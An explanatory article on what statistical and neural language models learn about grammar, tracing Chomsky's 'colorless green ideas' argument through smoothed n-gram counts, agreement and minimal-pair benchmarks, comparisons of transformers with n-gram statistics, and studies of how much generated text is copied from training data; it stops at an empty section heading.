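An English speaker reads "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence, but reads the same words in reverse order like a list, with a falling tone on each word. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in either string had ever occurred together. On that assumption, a table of word pairs or longer runs gives both strings a probability of zero. He concluded that statistical approximation "appears to be irrelevant to grammar". The example became famous when he repeated it in his 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*.

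Kornai searched old books for the word pairs and found "colorless green" in a mining journal of 1887, "ideas sleep" in a book of 1868 and "sleep furiously" in a volume of 1932. This disproves the assumption that these pairs were new, but it barely weakens the argument, because anyone can make up another nonsense sentence whose pairs really are new.

The more serious problem is that Chomsky's argument works only if a statistical model must give zero probability to anything absent from its sample, as Pereira (2000) points out in *Formal grammar and information theory*. A model built from raw counts does this, but smoothing gives unseen sequences some probability. One of the earliest smoothing methods, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, appeared in 1953.

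Smoothing alone does not solve the problem. If a program adds one to every count and none of the pairs occurred in the sample, both strings get a probability above zero, but the difference between them depends only on how common "colorless" and "furiously" are as single words, not on word order. To do better, a model has to apply what it learns about one word to similar words.

Pereira's model does this by replacing the single large table of word pairs with two much smaller ones. One gives, for each word x, the probability of each of 16 classes. The other gives, for each class, the probability of every word that might come next. To get from x to the next word y, the model adds up the routes through all 16 classes:

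p(y | x) = p(class 1 | x) × p(y | class 1) + … + p(class 16 | x) × p(y | class 16)

The program works out the classes itself from a body of newspaper text. Both tables start with arbitrary numbers. For every pair of neighbouring words in the text, the program uses the current numbers to calculate how likely each class is to have linked them. It treats those likelihoods as fractional counts, recalculates both tables from them, and repeats until the numbers settle. Words that appear next to similar words end up with similar entries. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the two tables hold 1.6 million numbers, compared with 2.5 billion in a full table of pairs, so each number is estimated from far more text.

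Some invented figures show how this helps with two words that never occurred together. Suppose "green" leads to a class made up mostly of nouns with probability 0.6, because the newspapers contain many phrases like "green door", and that class produces "ideas" with probability 0.001. Then "ideas" has a probability of at least 0.0006 after "green". In the reversed string, "green" has to follow "ideas". If "ideas" leads to a class of adjectives with probability 0.02, and that class produces "green" with probability 0.002, this route contributes 0.00004, which is one-fifteenth as much.

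When Pereira multiplied the real model's probabilities along each string, Chomsky's sentence came out about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. Each string has four pairs of neighbouring words, so an average advantage of about 21 to 1 per pair produces that ratio.

Pereira's model is a Markov chain of order 1, so it refutes Chomsky's statement that no Markov chain, of any order, can tell the two strings apart. Chomsky had treated the chain and the table of raw counts as the same thing. The same mistake underlies the argument that language models can only reproduce surface statistics. Still, Pereira tested only one pair of strings, and the result shows only that the model gives a higher probability to a familiar sequence of word types than to an unfamiliar one.

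It also doesn't answer the argument about finite states, and the 16-class model fails on much simpler sentences than that argument uses. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the model chooses the verb based only on "cabinet", although the verb has to agree with "keys". Miller and Chomsky give a longer example, "The people who called and wanted to rent your house … are from California". In the full sentence, the seventeenth word, "are", has to agree with the second. A table that reaches back that far would need 10^45 entries for a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. Even if a child learned patterns of word categories instead, with about four options at each point, there would be about 10^9 values to learn in a childhood of 10^8 seconds.

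That is a strong objection to learning grammar by counting. By the 2010s, researchers could test whether it also applied to neural networks that learn only by predicting the next word.

### Agreement across other words

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and had networks predict whether each verb was singular or plural from the words before it. The hard cases contain an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that differs in number from the subject, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are". The networks were LSTMs, which, like the character-level networks of 2015, have no fixed window.

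A network trained to choose between singular and plural verbs made errors on only 0.83 per cent of them. Most were easy because the subject often stands right next to its verb. Even a baseline network that received only the nouns, in order, had an error rate of about 5 per cent. With four attractors (nouns of the opposite number) between the subject and its verb, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6 per cent, while a nouns-only baseline's reached 84 per cent, far worse than guessing.

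Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM as an ordinary language model and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It was wrong 6.78 per cent of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A Google language model with about a billion weights, among the best of its day, was wrong on 28.5 per cent of sentences with just one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough for a model to learn the rule.

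That conclusion lasted about two years. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) reported better results on the same task with a more carefully tuned LSTM language model. It also ruled out the shortcut of relying on word associations. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model can choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, without tracking the subject.

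To remove such clues, they took sentences in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian in which at least three words separate two words that must agree. They then replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. One result begins "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". Like Chomsky's example, these sentences are grammatical but meaningless. They are also new, whereas people quote Chomsky's sentence so often on the web that it is no longer a fair test for a model trained there.

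The table gives the percentage of correct choices in two of the languages. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | English, original | English, nonsense | Italian, original | Italian, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed 5-gram counts | 63.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| LSTM restricted to five tokens | 70.2 | 58.2 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| LSTM with no fixed limit | 81.0 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 85.5 |

On the Italian nonsense sentences, a model based on word-sequence counts does barely better than guessing. An LSTM restricted to five tokens scores 25 points higher, although it has no more context than the count-based model. The gain comes from applying what it learns in one context to others. Removing the limit adds another 7.5 points, so longer memory also helps, but less. The English figures are less precise because the set has only 41 original sentences, built on two constructions. Gulordava and colleagues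 also gave the Italian test to native speakers online, and the best network scored not far below them.

### Minimal pairs

Agreement is only one part of grammar. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) covers 12 areas of English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is acceptable. Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The human score is how often individual English speakers chose the intended sentence.

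| Area of grammar | Acceptable / unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular verb forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Words such as "ever" | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
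| Limits on forming questions | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 areas | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram baseline did best on irregular verbs, where the deciding words tend to be close together, and scored at or below chance on reflexives and "ever". GPT-2 matched people on reflexives and nearly matched them on agreement, but scored 14 points below them on questions. According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), the templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge oddities such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argue that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still reflects the grammar.

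This defence works only for comparisons within a pair. Chomsky had also predicted that ranking all strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English would scatter grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why he was right. A string's probability depends both on whether it is grammatical and on how likely anyone is to express its message. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people rarely write about more than one moon. In a minimal pair the two messages are nearly the same, so most of this effect cancels out.

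Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from five English collections and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and tried raw probability as well as four versions adjusted for factors such as sentence length and word frequency. None of the five measures exceeded 75 per cent, where 50 per cent means no separation. Yet the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80 per cent of minimal pairs.

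No cutoff on raw probability could perfectly separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so if some ungrammatical string has a probability of one in a billion, fewer than a billion strings can be more probable. If English has infinitely many sentences, nearly all of them must be less probable than that ungrammatical string. Probability is evidence about grammar when comparing strings that express the same message, but a string's probability alone does not settle whether it is grammatical.

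Some linguists count it against language models that they need a second sentence for comparison, because people can judge a sentence on its own. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, therefore looked for a sign of grammaticality inside the networks. They ran 25 models, including four sizes of GPT-2, on sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical and recorded the list of numbers in the final hidden layer at the end of each sentence. They averaged these lists separately for the two groups, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction. They classified new sentences by which way their numbers pointed along it. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the labels shuffled.

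The direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across many kinds of error, including kinds absent from the sentences used to find it, and to some degree across languages. Differences in plausibility and other properties did not fully explain this. So the networks carry information about grammaticality that is mixed with other things in their output probabilities. The method cannot show whether a network uses this information when it generates text.

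### Writing a language and judging it

People who write good Finnish can usually spot a mistake in someone else's Finnish. In August 2026, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený reported in *M-GATE* that this does not always hold for language models. They tested 53 models on two tasks. In the first, the model translated English sentences into another language and back, and a panel of other models rated how much of the meaning survived. In the second, the model answered yes or no to whether a sentence contained a grammar or spelling mistake. For the second task, linguists wrote 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, half of them containing an error.

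GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort did best on the hardest translation items, scoring 0.82 out of 1. On grammar, where scores run from −1 to 1 and guessing earns 0, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.18. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest grammar score, 0.36, or about 68 per cent correct, and 29 of the 53 models did no better than chance.

The low scores are largely due to how Burkert and colleagues chose the sentences. They accepted a sentence only if at least two of five test models misjudged it, and then kept the hardest ones. On ordinary errors sampled without this filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no question may also understate what a model has learned. The benchmark therefore shows that a model can translate well and still miss a certain kind of mistake, but not that current models are generally bad at recognising ungrammatical sentences.

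One of the published examples is a Czech sentence about avoiding unnecessary mistakes. The verb *vyvarovat se* requires the genitive case, but the sentence uses the dative, which belongs to another verb with almost the same meaning. Three of the five test models accepted it. Across the benchmark, missed errors were more common than false alarms, and the models flagged only 45 per cent of the sentences. Burkert and colleagues suspect that this is because native speakers often make the same mistakes, which are therefore common in the training text.

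## How far n-gram counts explain what neural models predict

Neural models do better than word counts on sentences such as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", but most words in ordinary text are easier to predict. For those words, counts might give much the same predictions as a neural network. Researchers have been measuring the overlap since 2015, when a blog post about recurrent networks drew a reply that implemented a count-based model in about 30 lines of code.

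### Shakespeare and the Linux kernel

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained LSTMs, which have no fixed context window, to write one character at a time and marvelled at the results. A network trained on Shakespeare wrote imitation scenes from plays, and one trained on the Linux kernel's source code wrote text that looked like C code.

Goldberg replied in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models* that most readers were impressed for the wrong reasons. Goldberg wrote a character-level generator that estimated probabilities by counting and dividing, with no smoothing. On the same Shakespeare file, its output was poor at order 2 but read like English at order 4. Goldberg judged the output at orders 7 and 10 to be on a par with the network's, although a table with contexts that long also copies some of its source.

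The Linux code was much harder for the counting program. At order 10 the output was junk, and at order 15 it made some sense but jumped abruptly from one thing to another. At order 20 it looked quite good, but the indentation was wrong and the brackets did not match. Karpathy's samples were well indented, with correctly nested brackets, and every comment that opened was closed.

The two results differ because the useful information is at different distances from the character being predicted. Seven characters are about a word and a half, enough to finish the current word and make a plausible start on the next. In C, the brace that opens a block of code may come hundreds of characters before the one that closes it, and the text in between may contain no trace of the opening brace. To place the closing brace, a text generator has to keep track of how many blocks are open as it writes. Goldberg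 notes that a programmer could add this information to the table by hand, but that doing so would take human thought and make the model much more complex. The LSTM had apparently learned by itself what to keep track of, though Goldberg made this conditional on Karpathy not having picked out the best samples.

### A smoothed table against an LSTM

Within weeks, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They used Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and about six million characters of Linux code, and kept part of each for testing. Their n-gram models used a strong form of smoothing that falls back on shorter contexts. The table gives each model's average bits per character on the test text, converted from the paper's units.

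| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, 1 character of context | 3.46 | 3.90 |
| Counts, 4 characters | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| Counts, 7 characters | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| Counts, 20 characters | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Best LSTM | 1.56 | 1.21 |

On the novel, predictions from n-gram counts stop improving at seven characters. On the code they are still improving at twenty, because programmers repeat long stretches of text. The LSTM beats both tables, and its file is at most 11 megabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for the 20-character table. However, its lead is smaller on the code, where Goldberg thought the LSTM was impressive. The score is an average over all characters, so closing braces, which are only a small part of them, have little effect on it.

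Karpathy and colleagues therefore looked at closing braces separately and sorted them by distance from the matching opening brace. When that distance was at most 20 characters, the LSTM gave the closing brace only a slightly higher probability than the table did. Beyond 20 characters, the opening brace fell outside the table's context, and the table's probability for the closing brace stayed flat. The LSTM's advantage grew sharply up to about 60 characters and then slowly declined.

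They also found individual numbers inside the networks with a clear function. One started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character, which helps predict the line breaks about every 70 characters in their copy of the novel. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although training could only adjust the network for dependencies of up to 100 characters.

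Karpathy and colleagues counted a prediction as an error if the model gave the correct character a probability below one half. By that standard, the best LSTM made errors on 42 per cent of the characters in the novel's test text, and the n-gram table and the LSTM shared most of their errors. A table with nine characters of context or fewer would have been right in 18 per cent of the LSTM's errors. A small LSTM with 50,000 weights made about 44,000 more errors than the best one, which was 26 times as large. Such a table could have fixed about 36,000 of those extra errors, so making the network larger mostly improved predictions that n-gram counts could already get right.

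The LSTM consistently repeated its errors on names because it had not learned to copy a name from earlier in the text. For example, in "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him", if it failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary", it almost always failed on the second in the same way.

### Choosing a rule for every token

By 2024 most language models were transformers. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how often a prediction based on counts from the training text would match a transformer's. Nguyen used a transformer with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and one with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia.

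Nguyen's rules use up to seven tokens of context and treat each of those tokens in one of three ways. They can keep it, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches anything. For the context "the tired dog", one rule looks up what followed "the tired dog" in the training text. Dropping "tired" gives the counts for "the dog". With a wildcard, the rule pools everything that followed "the", any one token, and "dog". There are 378 different rules of this kind. For each token of a text outside the training data, the comparison works as follows:

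1. The transformer computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. Each rule produces its own probabilities from the training counts.
3. The program selects the rule whose probabilities are closest to the transformer's.
4. If that rule and the transformer have the same most likely token, they agree.

In one story, "Roxy loved to" is followed by "climb", but the transformer's most likely next word is "play". The closest rule, which uses a full stop, a wildcard and "loved to", also gives "play" as the most likely word, so this counts as agreement. Overall, the closest rule agreed with the transformer on 79 per cent of tokens in TinyStories and 68 per cent in Wikipedia.

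These figures are generous to n-grams because step 3 uses the transformer's own output. Suppose the transformer prefers "mat", most of the rules prefer "cat", and one rule prefers "mat" with similar probabilities. The program selects that one rule and records an agreement, even though nobody could have known in advance which rule to trust. The size of the effect is visible when the choice is narrower or absent:

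| Rules | How the program chooses | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest context, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training text | Fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Any unbroken run of the last tokens | Closest to the transformer | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, but can drop tokens | Closest to the transformer | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, but can also use wildcards | Closest to the transformer | 78.9% | 67.7% |

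Only the n-gram model in the first row could generate text without a transformer. On TinyStories, the first and last rows differ by 22 percentage points because the last row's method has more rules and selects among them after the transformer has made its prediction.

Agreement on the most likely token is also a loose test. Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for every word in the vocabulary, each certain of its own word, would always include a rule that agreed. Nguyen therefore also measured the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to make a rule's probabilities match the transformer's. The closest of all 378 rules differed from the transformer by an average of 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. The rules fall well short of reproducing the transformer's probabilities, even when they agree on the most likely token.

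Nguyen then trained Wikipedia models of three sizes. As size increased from 160 million to 1.4 billion weights, the share of tokens the models predicted correctly rose from 50.0 to 54.9 per cent, but their agreement with the closest rule rose only from 63.8 to 65.0 per cent.

Nguyen says the rules describe the transformer's predictions but do not explain them, since explaining them would require saying beforehand which rule applies and why. Nguyen took one partial step toward an explanation by training the same model five times on the same data in different orders. When the five models gave similar predictions for a context, there was usually a rule close to those predictions, even if the context was rare in the training text. When the models disagreed, no single rule could be close to all of them.

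### Models resemble n-gram models early in training

As a network trains, its predictions come to resemble those made from counts of longer and longer runs of text. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in 2015, when their LSTM behaved first like a network that could see only one character, then like ones that could see two, three and four. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen tested whether the pattern holds generally. They compared 1,418 training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, but they also trained models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

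For each snapshot, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the actual next word in tens of thousands of sentences that were not in the training text. They then fitted a formula to predict the logarithm of that probability from three quantities. These were how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text (with shorter runs as a fallback), and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it. The formula gives each quantity a weight, and the weights changed in the same order in every model:

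1. The weight on the word's overall frequency rises sharply, while the weight on five-word runs stays near zero or dips slightly below it. The weight on similarity of meaning also rises.
2. The weight on frequency falls and the weight on five-word runs rises.
3. Both weights level off.

At the peak of the frequency weight, the formula accounted for between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then fell sharply, most of all in the largest models, but never went below 50 per cent. In the same period, the largest models began to score higher than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these models were by then using more complex cues. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove it, and the formula would also miss any use of runs longer than five words.

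This n-gram-like stage is short. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that the Pythia models, a family of transformers built for research, match counts of word pairs and triples most closely around training step 1,000, when each model has processed about 2 billion of its 300 billion tokens.

People's eyes rest longer on less predictable words. Michaelov and Levy tested how well language models predict these reading times, using eye-tracking records that included those of 470 people who read 55 short passages. The models whose predictions were closest to n-gram counts best predicted how long people looked at each word. Models trained for longer predicted text better but reading times worse. Michaelov and Levy think that readers often have to move on to the next word before they have fully worked out the last few, so local word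 statistics have a large influence on reading speed.

Models appear to learn facts in a similar order. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) used counts from the training text to predict when each of three small Pythia models would start to reliably favour the correct answer to a factual question. In the two smallest models, the best-fitting formula relied on the frequencies of single words early in training and on those of word pairs and triples later.

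### Counting inside the prompt

All of these comparisons used counts from the training text. A transformer can also count n-grams in its context window, in effect building a small n-gram model of that text. The LSTM lacked this ability when it failed on the second "Mary".

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) isolated learning from the prompt by using invented languages. For each language, a program created a random finite-state machine with 4 to 12 states and used it to generate 10 to 20 strings. The model read these strings one symbol at a time and predicted each next symbol. Every test used a new machine, so counts from the training data did not help. Transformers did much better than LSTMs and most other designs. Most of these other networks did worse than an ordinary n-gram count over the prompt unless they had a very large amount of training data.

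To find out how the transformers did it, Akyürek and colleagues compared a 12-layer transformer's probabilities with those of several other predictors. They used the same distance measure as Nguyen, in which 0 means identical predictions.

| Predictor | Distance from the transformer |
|---|---|
| Small network that sees only n-gram frequencies from the prompt | 0.16 |
| Smoothed counts of three-symbol runs in the prompt | 0.21 |
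| Standard algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine | 0.31 |
| The machine's true probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions are closest to those of a method that learns how much weight to give each n-gram frequency. They are furthest from the true probabilities, so the transformer probably had not inferred the machine that generated the strings and used it to predict. Still, Akyürek and colleagues could partly tell from the transformer's activations whether two points in a string corresponded to the same state of the machine, and could do so better than with other kinds of network.

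They also found the components that do the matching. In an eight-layer transformer, attention heads in the second and third layers passed forward information about the preceding tokens. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the same two tokens. If the prompt ended in "nh", this head attended to every symbol that had followed an earlier "nh". Simpler heads that match a single token, called induction heads, also exist in models trained on ordinary text. Adding hand-built matching heads to models with 340 million weights lowered their perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7 per cent.

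*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that induction heads can count partial matches as well as exact ones. In the paper's analysis, the head compares the tokens just before each earlier position in the prompt with the latest tokens. Each matching token multiplies that position's weight by a fixed factor. The model then adds up the weights for each possible next token and divides by the total.

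Suppose the prompt is the toy sample, "the cat sat on the mat . the cat ate the rat .", followed by "on the". The head compares two tokens of context, and each match multiplies the weight by 10. The word "mat" followed "on the", so it gets a weight of 100. The second "cat" and "rat" each followed "the" but not "on the", so they get 10 each. Ten other positions have no match and get 1 each, so the weights total 130. The model gives "mat" 77 per cent, "cat" and "rat" about 8 per cent each, and the other words about 8 per cent between them. A plain order-2 count would give "mat" 100 per cent.

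The result is close to the old method of averaging predictions from different orders. A larger factor brings it closer to plain counting. D'Angelo and colleagues also found that a special token at the start of the prompt can work like adding a constant to every count. They trained small transformers on random order-2 Markov chains with five symbols, and the attention patterns the models learned matched the analysis. On chains where contexts ending in the same symbol have similar next-symbol probabilities, the transformers predicted better than counts with any fixed constant added.

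A transformer does some literal n-gram modelling of the prompt, which a table built from the training text cannot do. An order-2 table gives the same probabilities after "on the" whatever the rest of the prompt contains, whereas the transformer's probabilities depend on what followed "on the" earlier in the prompt.

### Random languages, where counting wins

If transformers were essentially tables of counts, they should be good at learning n-gram models. Svete and Cotterell had proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model exactly. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024), Svete, Borenstein and colleagues tested whether transformers learn such models when trained.

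They generated random n-gram models, sampled 50,000 training strings from each, and used them to train both transformers and classic smoothed-counting methods. In some of the random models, every context had its own arbitrary probabilities, so knowing what follows one context did not help predict what follows another. In others, a formula computed the probabilities from features of the tokens, so similar contexts had similar next-token probabilities. The scores below measure how far the learned probabilities were from the true ones, with 0 for a perfect match.

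| Random language | Smoothed counts | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Order 5, 8 symbols, arbitrary probabilities | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| Order 5, 8 symbols, similar contexts alike | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Order 7, 64 symbols, similar contexts alike | 25.7 | 9.5 |
| Order 11, 256 symbols, similar contexts alike | 89.9 | 34.0 |

An order-5 language with eight symbols has 32,768 full contexts, few enough for a program to estimate the probabilities for most of them directly from counts. When the probabilities are arbitrary, no method is better. The transformer did far worse than counting on this language, although some setting of its weights would have been exactly right. With 64 symbols and order 7 there are about 4 trillion contexts, so counting fails and a learner has to work out what similar contexts have in common. The transformer clearly beat counting there. A simpler network that was given the exact number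 of symbols to look at did better still, scoring 6.0 and 11.2 in the last two rows.

Transformers match n-gram counts on real text, but the result makes it unlikely that they do so by storing something like a table, because they are poor at memorising arbitrary tables. English word counts are not arbitrary. For example, "kitten" and "cat" are followed by similar words. A network that learns such regularities will reproduce many of the counts without storing each one.

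### Agreement on most tokens and differences in ability

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict or have no single right answer, and decent models all handle them in much the same way. A few of the other tokens may determine whether the output is correct.

The sums of ten-digit numbers from earlier give an exact example. Each sum has 33 tokens, and the last 11 are the answer. The program that adds correctly and a model that has learned the layout of the sums but cannot add both put the signs in the right places and give each digit of a new question a probability of one in ten. They assign identical probabilities to 22 of the 33 tokens, or two thirds of the text, but the program gets every sum right and the other model gets almost none right.

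In real text, too, good average performance can hide specific failures. The nouns-only network did well on verb agreement overall but failed on the sentences with the most misleading nouns. In the Linux code, the LSTM and the 20-character table differ by only 0.07 bits per character on average, yet the table cannot detect whether a distant brace is still open.

Differences in prediction also add up when a model generates text. The fixed n-gram rule in Nguyen's test chose the same token as the transformer 56.7 per cent of the time on TinyStories. If the disagreements fell at random and both always took their most likely token, they would write the same ten tokens in a row only about once in 290 attempts. After their first disagreement, they would be continuing different texts.

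## Whether fluent text is copied or newly composed

A program's text may read well because the program composes sentences well, or because it copies sentences that people wrote in its training text. Readers can rarely tell which, since nobody remembers billions of web pages. Researchers later designed a score called HUSE to catch the copying that readers miss. Copying is easier to check for in a Markov-chain generator's output, because anyone can search its source file.

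### Longer contexts, longer copies

Higher-order samples read better, as Chomsky pointed out, because they copy longer runs. Papadopoulos, Roy and Pachet (2014), in *Avoiding Plagiarism in Markov Sequence Generation*, use a training text small enough to show how this happens. It is the single word ABRACADABRA, with each letter as a token. Counting by hand gives the number of different letters that can follow each context:

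| Order | Contexts | Different followers, added up over all contexts | Average per context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 1 |

In a Markov generator of order 1 trained on the word ABRACADABRA, only A has more than one possible follower (B, C or D). At order 2, every pair of letters has a single follower, so a program that starts with AB can only write ABRACADABRACADABRA and so on. Each new letter depends only on the previous two, yet the output reproduces the whole 11-letter source.

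With a real book, the program needs longer contexts before it mostly copies. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used an English translation of *Eugene Onegin* with 32,719 words, 6,919 of them different. Each different word occurs about five times on average, and each occurrence has one follower, so at order 1 a word has on average at most about five different followers. Longer contexts occur less often, so the average falls towards one. The program then copies until it reaches a context with more than one continuation in the book. If one context in twenty had two equally likely continuations, the program would leave the passage it was copying about once every forty words.

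Papadopoulos and colleagues generated a few hundred texts and measured the longest run of words that each had copied from the book. The median was 9 words at order 3, 45 at order 4 and 78 at order 5. (It was also 78 at order 6, perhaps because the texts were hardly longer than that.)

One way to limit copying is to forbid the generator to write any run of a chosen length that occurs in the source. If the source is ABRACADABRA, an order-1 generator that is barred from copying four letters in a row can still write RADADACAB. The ban guarantees that this string does not occur in the source, but not that it is a word. Newer generators face the same compromise between avoiding copying and resembling the source. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (2026) describes long contexts as the way to keep a style and short ones as the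 way to move away from the source when the output comes too close to copying.

Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018) compared Markov chains with an LSTM in *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*. They trained both on 18 works by Charles Dickens (about 24 million characters), and both generated text one character at a time.

| Text | Sample | Longest run copied from Dickens, in characters |
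|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, order 2 | "shis thed to goin blie" | 19 |
| Markov chain, order 10 | "handed downstairs with pleasure the great Constitutions" | 73 |
| Markov chain, order 12 | "Mr Witherden the notary, too, regarded him" | 125 |
| LSTM, temperatures 0.4 to 1.2 | "The old man entered the other side" | 40 to 60 |
| *Oliver Twist*, compared with five other Dickens novels | | 45 |

The last row is a human baseline. The LSTM copied Dickens about as much as Dickens repeated himself, though the comparison is rough because a longer text has more chances to contain a long match. Still, the LSTM wrote readable phrases with much less copying than the order-12 chain. Copying did little to improve the chain's text beyond the phrase. Over distances of 100 to 10,000 characters, the statistical patterns in all the Markov texts resembled those of a shuffled Dickens, while the LSTM's were closer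 to those of the original.

### Novelty, originality and truth

An n-gram in a generated text is novel if it does not occur in the training text. Similarly, a sentence's grammatical structure is novel if no training sentence has the same structure, regardless of its words. "The cat ate the rat" and "the judge read the letter" share a structure, so if the training text contains the first but not the second, the second is a new sequence of words with a structure that is not novel.

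The result depends heavily on the length of the n-gram. Almost all the words in a new text have appeared in earlier text, but almost none of its 50-word sequences have, whoever wrote it. A novelty score therefore needs a baseline of human text that was not in the training data. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) reports that 11.0 per cent of 13-token sequences and 1.0 per cent of 50-token sequences in passages held back from training also occurred in the training portion. Some text appears more than once in any large collection, for instance in reprints. If 11 per cent of a model's 13-token sequences occurred in its training text, the model would be repeating that text no more than these human passages do.

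Originality concerns where an idea or its wording came from, which n-gram novelty doesn't measure. A close paraphrase of someone else's paragraph can consist almost entirely of novel n-grams. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) makes this objection to n-gram measures and compares meanings instead. Conversely, a stock phrase such as "to the best of my understanding" is a copy that nobody would call plagiarism.

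New text can also be false, like the cat generator's "the cat ate the mat ." *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) tries to account for quality by taking the harmonic mean of quality and n-gram originality, an average that is near zero if either figure is. RADADACAB would score low on this measure. But another language model, GPT-4o, grades the quality, so the score is only as reliable as that model's judgement.

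### GPT-2 and its contemporaries

The best-known study of novelty in early neural models is *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, which McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues first posted in 2021. They tested GPT-2, which was trained on web pages, and three models trained on Wikipedia articles: an LSTM, a transformer and Transformer-XL, a transformer variant with a longer memory. Their baseline was human text from each model's test set, which was not used in training.

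They measured novelty in n-grams of different lengths and in grammar, from single dependencies to the structure of the whole sentence. A dependency is a link between two words, such as a verb and its subject. If "kitten" is never the subject of "argued" in the training text, then "the kitten argued" contains a novel dependency.

The models' text was clearly less novel than the human text at small scales, such as single dependencies, but at least as novel at the scale of whole sentences. The models tended to use familiar combinations of words but built new sentences out of them, so they were not only retrieving sentences. They did sometimes copy text, however, including passages of more than 1,000 words.

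Producing new sentences is only weak evidence of skill, because an order-1 Markov chain can do it too. McCoy and colleagues therefore also checked GPT-2's novel text manually. Its new words and sentences were usually well formed, which is evidence against the idea that GPT-2 was only joining pieces of its training text. However, errors of meaning were fairly common, and some passages contradicted themselves.

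Exact n-gram matching misses some borrowing. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (2022) found that GPT-2 reused core ideas from its training text as well as words and sentences. Reuse was more common in larger versions and with some methods of choosing the next token.

### Chat models and human writers

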